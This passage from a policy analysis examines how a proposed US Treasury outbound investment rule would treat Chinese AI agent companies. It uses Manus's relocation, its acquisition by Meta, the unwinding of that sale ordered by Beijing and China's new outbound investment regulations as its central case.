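It would have been easier to decide whether Manus was Chinese. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal expands "principal place of business" to include the location of a company's main business activities, regardless of its formal headquarters. Manus's management was probably in Beijing in April 2025, so the old definition likely covered the company too. The new wording matters more for companies whose executives have left China while their engineers remain. A company with its chief executive in Singapore and most of its staff in Wuhan could no longer rely on its managers' location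 to avoid being treated as Chinese.

By August 2025 Manus's offices in China were empty, and its main business activities were presumably elsewhere. Neither version of the place-of-business test would clearly cover a company that had moved out so completely. Whether the 2025 rules covered it would depend largely on whether Chinese persons together owned at least half of it.

The proposal adds a test of control. According to Rhodium Group, it would cover a company if a Chinese citizen, permanent resident, company or government body has the power to decide how it is run, through voting shares, a contract "or otherwise". Manus's founders were Chinese citizens. If they could direct the company through voting rights or a shareholder agreement, it would be covered even if all its staff were in Singapore and non-Chinese investors owned most of its shares. It is unclear whether "or otherwise" would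 include a Chinese chief executive who runs the company day to day but whom an independent board can dismiss.

The control test could also cover some offshore holding companies that the Act's ownership test seemed to exclude. A Cayman parent with mostly non-Chinese shareholders would still be covered if its Chinese founder directed its management.

Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably widened these tests to prevent another case like Manus, and says Treasury struggled to justify its review of Benchmark's investment after Manus moved to Singapore. The first point is plausible. But Benchmark invested, and Treasury sent its inquiry, before the reported move, so the new tests would do more to stop a future company from copying Manus's relocation than to close a gap that Benchmark had used.

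### Exceptions and Americans at foreign funds

Wiseman and Tang write that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. They describe the floor as a limit on the whole rule, so smaller investments would be exempt from both the ban and the duty to notify. An American could, for example, put $25,000 into a friend's agent startup in Shenzhen. Amidi's investment of about $92,478 would exceed the floor, and a venture capital round like Benchmark's would exceed it many times over.

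The wider ban would also affect Americans who work for foreign investors. The 2025 rules already bar them from directing deals that would be illegal for a US person. Since the proposal would prohibit all covered AI deals, an American partner at a Singapore fund would have to recuse themselves from many more deals. American executives at non-US companies would also have to personally notify Treasury of any notifiable deal they "knowingly" direct, but that duty would matter mainly for chips and other sectors that keep a notification tier.

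Rhodium Group expects such burdens to make foreign companies see American staff as liabilities. It also expects Washington to press trading partners to adopt similar limits, partly because of complaints that foreign competitors could still make deals forbidden to Americans.

### How large a change is it?

WilmerHale calls the proposal a "major expansion" of the rules. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) says it would keep the general framework and make "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered. The two law firms disagree less than those phrases suggest, since Wiley also lists the AI and biotechnology restrictions among the most significant changes. Investors would still have to work out for themselves whether a deal is covered, and some deals in other technologies would still require only notification.

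For Chinese AI companies, WilmerHale's description is more accurate. A startup with a small civilian model, which now faces no restrictions on American investment, would be closed to most of it. The change is even larger for agent companies if writing the software counts as development. Adding Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries is a smaller change, because other American restrictions already limit investment there.

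Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026, and the Act requires a final rule within 450 days of enactment, by March 13, 2027. Comments could make a real difference to application companies, since Treasury added its notes on third-party models and internal fine-tuning to the 2025 rules after companies complained that the draft was too broad. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was "just the first step in a fairly long process".

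The proposal adds applicability dates so that the 2025 rules will continue to govern investments made before the new rule applies. Treasury would therefore still have to judge Benchmark's investment in Manus by the tests in the 2025 rules.

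## Would cutting off US money slow Chinese agent companies, and how has Beijing responded?

A ban on American investment would slow a Chinese agent company only if it could not get the same money and help elsewhere. Manus provides the most evidence because it took American money in 2025, which Chinese investors replaced in 2026.

### The case for covering agent companies

The US program is based on the assumption that American investors provide more than money. A startup that sells to foreign customers probably gains the most from the investors' contacts and reputation.

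By December 2025, after Benchmark's round, Manus reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, according to the timeline in Chambers. Its success fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because Manus was already famous before Benchmark invested and no public evidence shows which customers or hires it owed to Benchmark.

American investors were once prominent in Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2023 that Americans had joined about 17 percent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 through 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all the money the companies took in, which suggests that Americans tended to join the larger rounds. The American share of the money was smaller than 37 percent, because the total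 includes what Chinese and other investors put into the same deals. These figures are also dated, since they end three years before the 2025 rules took effect and before Sequoia separated from its Chinese arm, now HSG.

Another argument is that agent software can advance what AI can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues examined techniques such as giving a model tools or having it choose the best of several answers. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Suppose a company uses a model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations, half the notice threshold in the 2025 rules. A fivefold gain would make it perform, on the relevant tasks, like a model trained with 2.5 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold, but the compute test would ignore most of that gain.

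The estimates come from models of 2023 and earlier. Developers have since trained much of this behavior into the models themselves, which may leave less for outside software to add. In Manus's latest figures, which come from its own tests, its new agent framework, Cascade, used 23.2 percent fewer tokens than the previous system, finished tasks in 28.2 percent less time and cost 32 percent less to run, according to 张 in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A cheaper agent can make more attempts for the same money, but these results don't show that it can do anything new. The article also notes doubts about how much room is left for independent agent companies, now that OpenAI and Anthropic build agents into their main products and free open-source agents keep improving.

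Supporters of coverage can also point out that investors could easily get around a rule limited to model developers. A Chinese group could train models in one company and build its agent in another, which would pay the first for access. Americans could legally fund the agent company, and some of their money would reach the model developer as fees. An agent company could also raise American money while using outside models, then begin training its own a year later. Treasury could try to close these loopholes by treating affiliated companies as one, but that would not cover an independent model supplier.

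### From Singapore to Meta and back

Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. In the process, it laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to the ChinaTechNews article *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Meta did not disclose the price, but the Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025). A Meta spokesperson also said that Manus would end its services and operations in China (Fortune, 2025).

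China's commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it would examine the sale. In March, officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to the news site Catenaa. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, announced that it was prohibiting the acquisition and ordering the parties to undo it. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

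Meta began the separation in early June. It barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to move their Manus projects elsewhere, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On August 11, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since December 29 and gave them until August 23 to save copies. Manus formally resumed independent operations on September 1, and TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the founding team is in charge.

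Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other former investors paid $2 billion to buy Manus from Meta, and Tencent took Benchmark's former stake, according to a person close to Manus who spoke to Caixin. Benchmark did not reinvest, and taking its stake made Tencent the largest shareholder. The Financial Times had reported in July that Tencent would remain a minority owner (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*).

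Benchmark probably made a large profit. Meta's price was about four times the $500 million valuation of the 2025 round. If the $75 million invested in that round bought 15 percent of Manus and later share issues did not dilute the stake, it was worth about $300 million when Meta bought the company. The buyback money went to Meta, so Benchmark presumably kept its gain, though the terms are not public.

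### Can other money replace American money?

On October 8, 2026, Manus's parent announced a new round of more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led it, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again, according to *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026). The round was more than six times the size of Benchmark's. 张 reports that it valued the company at about $4 billion, twice the buyback price. That article calls the round the largest ever for a Chinese startup built around agents.

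None of the named investors is American. Some American money may still have reached Manus indirectly, because Chinese venture funds have often raised capital from US pension funds and endowments. The announcement does not identify the funds' own backers.

The round shows that a successful agent company can do without an American lead investor, but it shows much less about startups that have yet to find customers. Manus's annualized revenue was $400 million to $500 million by July 2026, according to Financial Times sources cited in *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026), and many investors would want a share of such a company. Another source in the same report doubted that Manus could keep growing as quickly outside Meta, so some of its appeal in October may have come from eight months under an American owner.

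Chinese money was also available to Manus in 2025, from its existing backers and from the officials whose offers it turned down. If Treasury had blocked Benchmark, the company would probably have found another investor, perhaps at a lower price. Nobody can say whether it would have grown as fast on Chinese money alone. The case is also unusual because a government order, not the market, brought the Chinese investors back.

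### Drawing founders and revenue away from China

Microsoft's Brad Smith told senators that America gains when talented foreigners come to it for capital. For most of 2025, Manus seemed to support that argument. The company moved its core team out of China within months of taking American money, and Meta had bought it by the end of the year. If the sale had stood, the United States would have gained a leading agent company and its engineers for little more than Meta's purchase price.

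American money may not have caused Manus to leave China, however. Some people suspected that it moved partly to soften the effect of US investment restrictions. If so, the restrictions contributed to its departure.

American funding may have helped the team leave China, but Beijing was able to bring much of the business back. The company that announced the October round was Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, and all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing. It is assembling a team to build a product for the Chinese market. In June, Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China so it could list in Hong Kong, according to a report in The Information summarized by Deborah Sophia of Reuters.

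Opponents of a broad ban also argue that a Chinese agent built on American models earns money for American companies. Manus's agent relied largely on Western models, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). Part of what its customers paid therefore went to the developers of those models, though Manus has not published how much.

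That income depends on the American labs' willingness to sell. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50 percent owned by companies headquartered in China. If the buyback and the October round put Manus over that threshold, it could lose access to Claude regardless of what Treasury decides. Manus has also begun working with Chinese model developers on its domestic product. A ban on American investment would give such companies one less reason to stay with American suppliers, but the labs' own restrictions already push them toward Chinese models.

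Another worry is that the rules would cover harmless products. Manus's newest product, Cue, answers phone calls, makes payments within a budget the user sets and divides up chores in a group chat, none of which seems to pose a military threat. But Cue shares its infrastructure with Manus's main agent, and Xiao compares his strategy to selling computers, which people use for work, creative projects and entertainment. Both sides can use that comparison, because a general-purpose assistant is not a weapon, but its developer can't list in advance everything customers will do with it.

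### Beijing's reasons for undoing the sale

The April order gave no reasons. The text in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) says only that the office in charge of security reviews acted "in accordance with laws and regulations". In January the commerce ministry had said it would check compliance with rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers and mergers. It never announced that Manus had broken any of them. The security review rules are the only ones officials are known to have applied.

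Both companies were legally foreign, so Beijing needed a connection to China to review the deal. Chinese law covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly", and the order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company. Chambers infers that officials treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. Neither party could appeal, because Chinese law makes security review decisions final.

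Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that officials worried about losing agent technology, data and skilled engineers to a major American company, and saw the move to Singapore as a way around Chinese regulation. He also thinks the sale raised serious concerns under China's export controls. This is less certain, because the export list's entry on AI interfaces covers those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus's technology falls under it.

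The order is some of the best evidence that an agent company can matter strategically even when others train its models, because Beijing was willing to reverse a completed $2 billion sale to keep one from being American-owned. But this only shows what Chinese officials believed. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the order came weeks before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing, so it may also have served as leverage.

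Some people in China had criticized the sale for leaking technology to the United States, and some defended the order. In the Chambers analysis, a Chinese lawyer complains about teams that use China's data, affordable engineers and cheap electricity to build a product, then move the company abroad and sell it to an American giant. He sees the order as protection for the domestic industry and a warning to others.

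Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, also defended the decision, under a headline denying that it stopped AI companies from going abroad. It reported that some people found it natural to block a sale of the whole company to foreigners, some expected an era of heavy regulation, and others asked whether the rules for Chinese companies abroad had changed for good. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the order would chill China's AI sector.

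### China's own investment controls

Five weeks after the order, China published rules that make it harder to repeat Manus's move. Premier Li Qiang had signed the Regulations on Outbound Investment as Decree No. 837 on May 5, and they took effect on July 1, 2026. While the American program restricts money going into China, these regulations govern money, shares and other assets that people and companies in China put into businesses abroad. Because they cover individual residents, a founder who transfers a Beijing startup to a Cayman Islands parent may count as an outbound investor.

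The rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, bar investors from getting around export limits by sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, or providing training or technical guidance across the border. This applies only to technology whose export China prohibits or restricts, which may not include a typical agent. A separate, broader article lets officials conduct a security review of any overseas investment that may affect national security, and of later transfers of the assets involved. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* says the rules may reach deals and reorganizations entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered.

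Officials can order anyone who makes a prohibited investment to dispose of it, and can confiscate the gains. The fine for ignoring such an order is only 0.5 to 1 percent of the amount invested, far below the American maximum of at least twice a deal's value. Having to reverse the move would matter much more to a founder than the fine.

Officials explained the decree in Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026). They cited rising geopolitical risk and fiercer international competition, and said China had relied too long on scattered departmental rules. They did not present the decree as a response to Manus, though it covers much of what Manus did.

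None of this is a general ban on American money in Chinese AI companies. Under the older security review, a foreign investor must file in advance if it would gain "actual control" of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Zhou notes that a stake below half can count as control if it gives the investor material influence over decisions, personnel, finance or technology. A 15 percent stake with one board seat would often not meet that test, but a lawyer could not rule out that it would.

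Beijing has also made such stakes less attractive by making them harder to sell. Venture investors make their money when they sell, and after Manus they can't count on selling a Chinese-founded agent company to an American buyer. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator is also making it harder to list Chinese businesses through offshore parent companies, another common way for foreign investors to cash out. American funds might therefore invest less in these companies even if Treasury left its rules unchanged.

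China's foreign ministry condemned the 2025 rules when Treasury completed them in October 2024, and said it had protested to Washington. Decree No. 837 added ways to retaliate, which officials call "necessary and defensive measures" in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). Beijing may now put people and organizations on a countermeasures list if they helped write or carry out another country's discriminatory investment restrictions on China. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* counts the decree among Beijing's tools of economic coercion.

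It is unclear whether Beijing could use those powers to respond to the proposed 2026 rule, because the decree's stated purpose is to protect Chinese investments abroad, and the rule would restrict American investments in China. But another article of the decree allows penalties against foreign organizations that break off normal dealings with Chinese companies "in violation of normal market transaction principles". An American fund that abandoned a planned investment in a Beijing startup to comply with Treasury's ban could be accused of this. The penalties include limits on trading with China, investing there and entering the country.
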